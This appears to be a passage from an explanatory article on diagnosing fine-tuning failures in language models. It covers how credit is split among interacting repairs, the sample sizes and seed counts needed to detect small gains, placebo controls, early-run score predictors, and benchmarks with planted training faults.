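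Whether two repairs reinforce each other can depend on whether their effects are expected to multiply or add. In the company's experiment, the assistant originally fails in 20% of cases. Tuning alone leaves 75% of those failures, and broader data alone leaves 60%. Multiplying these proportions gives an expected failure rate of 20% × 0.75 × 0.60 = 9%, while subtracting the two separate reductions of 5 and 8 points gives 7%. The actual rate is 6%, which is 3 points better than the first estimate and 1 point better than the second.

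The averages describe the effects of the repairs and do not measure the error terms. In the earlier breakdown of the 20%, optimisation error was 5 points and target mismatch 8, leaving 7 points from other sources. The two repairs bring the rate down to 6%, so they must also have removed some of those 7 points. For instance, the broader data set may have reduced estimation error because it contained more examples.

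The company then raises the adapter's rank from 8 to 32 and tunes the learning rate again. Failures fall from 6% to 5%, so the company attributes 1 percentage point to capacity. If it had tested the larger adapter first, while the learning rate was still too low, failures might have fallen from 20% to 17%, partly because of the link between rank and learning rate described earlier. The company would then have attributed all 3 points to capacity.

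To average over all six orders of three repairs, the company would need results for all eight combinations, and it has only five. With five repairs, it would need results for 32. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system for improving small language models that avoids this problem by not dividing the credit among repairs. The paper argues that data, training settings and the form of supervision interact "in ways that cannot be decomposed". For example, demonstrations with worked reasoning may need more training passes than demonstrations that give only the answer. The system instead searches for a good combination, and for models already in use it rejects any update that makes more than two previously correct answers wrong.

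A company that only wants a working assistant could do the same. But attribution is sometimes possible. Wever and colleagues found that single settings and small groups of settings explained most of the improvement on their benchmarks, though these covered the tuning of learning algorithms in general, not language-model fine-tuning specifically.

### Detecting a one-point change

On 200 test cases, the gain from the larger adapter is a fall from 12 failures to 10, which could easily be chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of cases needed. To detect a true difference of δ 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, the company needs

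n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · v / δ²

where v is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores. If each model gets its own set of cases, v is 0.06 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.104. With δ = 0.01, that means about 8,200 cases for each model. The 5-point gain from tuning needs only about 900, and the 8-point gain from broader data about 330.

Testing both models on the same cases is more efficient because the models tend to fail on the same ones. Suppose the larger adapter corrects 2% of cases and breaks 1%. Then v is 0.03 − 0.01², and about 2,350 cases are enough. Averaging several answers to each question also reduces the noise. In Miller's example with 198 questions, averaging ten answers per question instead of using one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that on a mathematics test, the choice of questions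 typically contributed less than half as much noise as the variation in the models' answers.

These calculations compare two particular trained models. A claim about the repair itself must also allow for variation between training runs, which can be much larger. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The gap between the best and worst seeds was larger than any effect they had earlier measured while building five more training sets to improve the score. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports similar variation on one language task, with a standard deviation of about 4.3 points across five seeds.

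Each version needs roughly 2(2.8σ/Δ)² runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference to detect. If σ is 1 point, the company needs 16 runs of each adapter to detect a one-point gain. If σ is 4.4 points, as Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated, it needs about 300. Their estimate is very uncertain because it comes from three runs, which are consistent with a σ anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

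The extra point from combining two repairs is even harder to detect, because it depends on four failure rates instead of two. Even if σ were 1 point, the company would need about 32 runs of each of the four versions. With a few runs of each, it could show that both repairs help, but not that they reinforce each other, so it has little reason to argue over whether to credit tuning with 5 points or 6.

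### Training examples that stay unlearned

Xue and colleagues also used repairs to diagnose failures, but on the individual training examples that their models had failed to learn, an average of 15.3% across ten data sets. They tried a repair for each of their five proposed causes:

| Proposed cause | Share of unlearned examples | Repair | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pretrained model lacks background knowledge | 18.7% | More pretraining on retrieved documents, then fine-tuning again | 9.4 to 14.1 points |
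| The example conflicts with what the model learned in pretraining | 13.2% | The same, with documents on the disputed facts | 1.6 to 2.8 points |
| Training examples contradict each other | 14.1% | Delete wrong examples and keep conflicting ones in separate batches | 2.5 to 2.9 points |
| Later examples overwrite earlier ones | 17.4% | Shuffle the data and repeat examples the model is forgetting | 1.2 to 1.5 points |
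| Rare or complex patterns get too little training | 14.6% | Add passes until validation results stop improving | 1.8 to 1.9 points |

The gains can't be used to rank the causes by importance, because the team measured them on different tests. The shares add up to 78%, so more than a fifth of the unlearned examples have no listed cause. The team also checked the causes one after another, so if an example both contradicts another and requires missing knowledge, its label may depend on which check comes first. The credit for a repair similarly depends on the order in which repairs are made.

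The 15.3% depends on the multiple-choice test and cut-off described earlier. The model attempted each question five times, and an example counted as unlearned only if every answer was wrong. If there are four options, as in the team's illustration, a model that guesses at random gets all five wrong 24% of the time. The model could therefore produce the 15.3% by guessing on about 65% of the examples, or by consistently choosing a wrong option on 15.3% of them. The team reports that the same examples stayed unlearned across random seeds and repeated sampling, which makes consistent errors the more likely explanation.

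The multiple-choice format can raise or lower the rate. A model might recognise the right answer among four options but be unable to write it, and very plausible wrong options would make the examples look harder to learn. The Greek study shows that changing the format alone can turn an apparent loss into a gain. A useful check would be to have people grade the model's free-form answers to a few hundred of the unlearned examples.

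Other thresholds affect which cause an example is assigned. One of the team's measures treats knowledge as present only if the original model answers correctly more than 80% of the time, so it counts the knowledge as absent when the model is right in seven attempts out of ten. Changing the cut-off would move examples between categories without any change in the model.

### Whether a repair that helps proves the cause

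The study's strongest evidence concerns missing knowledge. On MedQA, a set of medical questions, the models had learned 65.3% of the examples after two passes. Ten passes raised this only to 66.8%, whereas further pretraining followed by fine-tuning raised it to 82.1%. Three other data sets gave similar results, so short training is an unlikely explanation for most of those failures. The results don't show that the models lacked capacity, because if training could change every weight throughout, the extra pretraining left the hypothesis class unchanged and gave fine-tuning a better starting point within it.

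It is harder to say what the extra pretraining repaired. Xue and colleagues used it for both missing knowledge and conflicts with earlier knowledge, so an improvement doesn't show which of the two was the problem. The pretraining might also help for another reason, such as making the model more familiar with medical language.

A placebo can test this. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) uses one to study why AI agents fail at long security tasks. It runs each task three times under matched conditions, once with no extra message, once with information about the suspected obstacle, and once with a placebo message that has the same structure but no useful guidance. For Xue and colleagues' repair, the placebo would be the same amount of further pretraining on unrelated text.

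Kirouane and Petrocheilos used a similar control for data selection. They picked 15,607 training examples whose reasoning seemed well structured, and a model trained on them scored 69.5, the same as a model trained on all 62,562. A model trained on the same number of randomly chosen examples scored 69.0, so matching the full dataset's score is little evidence that their selection method helped.

If a diagnosis is correct, the repair should also help most on the examples with the diagnosed problem. Xue and colleagues could apply further pretraining to all five groups of unlearned examples. If accuracy rose by 15 points in the missing-knowledge group and by 2 in the others, their diagnosis would be much more convincing than if every group gained 8 points. They have some evidence of this kind for forgetting. Shuffling and repeating examples raised the quality score for the first tenth of the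 summarisation data from 0.41 to 0.53, while the score for the last tenth barely changed.

A repair can also fail when the diagnosis is right, so a failed repair does not rule the diagnosis out. Further pretraining lowered OLMo2-7B's results on all six general benchmarks, by 1.2% to 8.1%. Xue and colleagues suggest that the model was still adjusting to the new information, but they also give examples in which its answers moved towards the facts in the fine-tuning data. The extra pretraining may have corrected specific facts while damaging other abilities.

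### Predicting a poor run from its early signals

Some methods try to identify a problem without testing a repair. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) predicts the final score of a fine-tuning run from features of its data, such as the proportion of near-duplicate examples, and features of a 100-step trial run, such as the stability of the early loss. The team trained the predictor on earlier LoRA runs from a collection of more than 1,300 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

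On 370 held-out runs, 95.1% of the predictions were within 3 points of the true score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Extending the early loss curve was that accurate for 32.8% of runs. Predictors built for two other models, from smaller collections of runs, were that accurate for 73% to 75%. By launching only the runs with a predicted score of at least 55%, a team would have kept 94.5% of the successful ones and saved 58.4% of the computation.

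TuneAhead also uses Shapley values to divide each prediction among the features. The arithmetic resembles the company's average over orders, but TuneAhead divides the output of a statistical model, whereas the company divides a change in the failure rate that it produced by altering the training. A high duplicate rate can lower TuneAhead's prediction because duplicates often occur in poorly prepared data sets, even if removing them would make no difference.

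A predictor can be right that a run will fail without identifying the cause. The predictor correctly predicted that one run would fail, and the main warning signs were an unstable loss, many duplicates and many unusual examples. Luo and colleagues lowered the learning rate, changed two other optimiser settings, and removed duplicates and outliers. The score rose from 20.2% to 48.7%. Since they made all the changes together, the improvement could have come from the optimiser settings, the data cleaning or the combination. To find out, they would need at least the two missing runs of a two-by-two experiment, one with only the new settings and one with only the cleaned data.

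### Testing a diagnosis on known faults

In an ordinary failure, nobody knows the true cause, so nobody can count how often a diagnostic method is right. A successful repair doesn't reliably confirm the diagnosis, because it may have worked for another reason. To measure a method's accuracy, researchers have to create the fault themselves.

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust LLM Post-Training*, did this for reinforcement learning. Their benchmark, RFT-FaultBench, contains 779 training runs on an arithmetic task, of which 768 have one of 16 planted faults. These include inflated rewards, frozen updates and corrupted tool outputs. The "hard" versions have weaker or more localised symptoms. The team then built a system that looks for faults in records of the reward, KL divergence, response length and similar signals:

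| Measure | Easy faults | Hard faults |
|---|---|---|
| Share of faulty runs detected | 78.8% | 58.7% |
| F1 score for detection | 88.0% | 73.9% |
| F1 score for naming the fault type | 85.5% | 42.2% |

F1 combines the share of faults a method finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. Even for the hard faults, the results for naming faults are well above the roughly 6% that guessing among 16 types would give. The detection scores are less impressive than they look because the benchmark has only 11 normal runs, so a program that called every run faulty would score over 98%. The published figures imply one false alarm among those runs, but 11 runs are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate. If the rate is one in 11 and a tenth of a company's runs have subtle faults, only about 42% of the alarms will be correct.

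The benchmark may also make diagnosis too easy. Zhang and colleagues kept a run only if its records matched the expected signs of its fault, which excludes faults that leave no such signs. None of the benchmark's 16 fault types is an adapter that is too small, a shortage of examples or a missing kind of case, so it can't be used to test whether a method distinguishes those causes from poor optimisation.

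Fixing a fault is evidently harder than identifying it. Their automatic repairs reduced symptom severity in 46.25% of cases, but in the median case the symptoms got 5.84% worse. Some runs would probably have improved by chance if the team had repeated them without repairs, so this success rate also needs a placebo for comparison.

The company could test its own procedure in the same way. It would start from the repaired assistant and plant one fault at a time, such as a learning rate ten times too low, a training set without silent failures, or contradictory labels in a tenth of the examples. Someone who doesn't know the fault would then run the tests in order and name a cause. If they were right in 16 of 20 trials, the estimated accuracy would be 80%, with a 95% interval from about 56% to 94%. To plant a capacity fault, the company would first have to confirm that a smaller adapter still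 fails after thorough tuning, since even a rank-1 adapter may be enough for some behaviours.

Some trials should have no planted fault, only a new random seed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier measurement method that includes both kinds of check, comparing two samples from the same model, where any difference is noise, and using controls with a known effect. A procedure that attributes a failure to the adapter when only the seed has changed isn't ready for use, however many planted faults it finds. The company should also plant some faults in pairs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real failures may be more entangled than theirs, and a procedure that works on single faults could miss the smaller of two.
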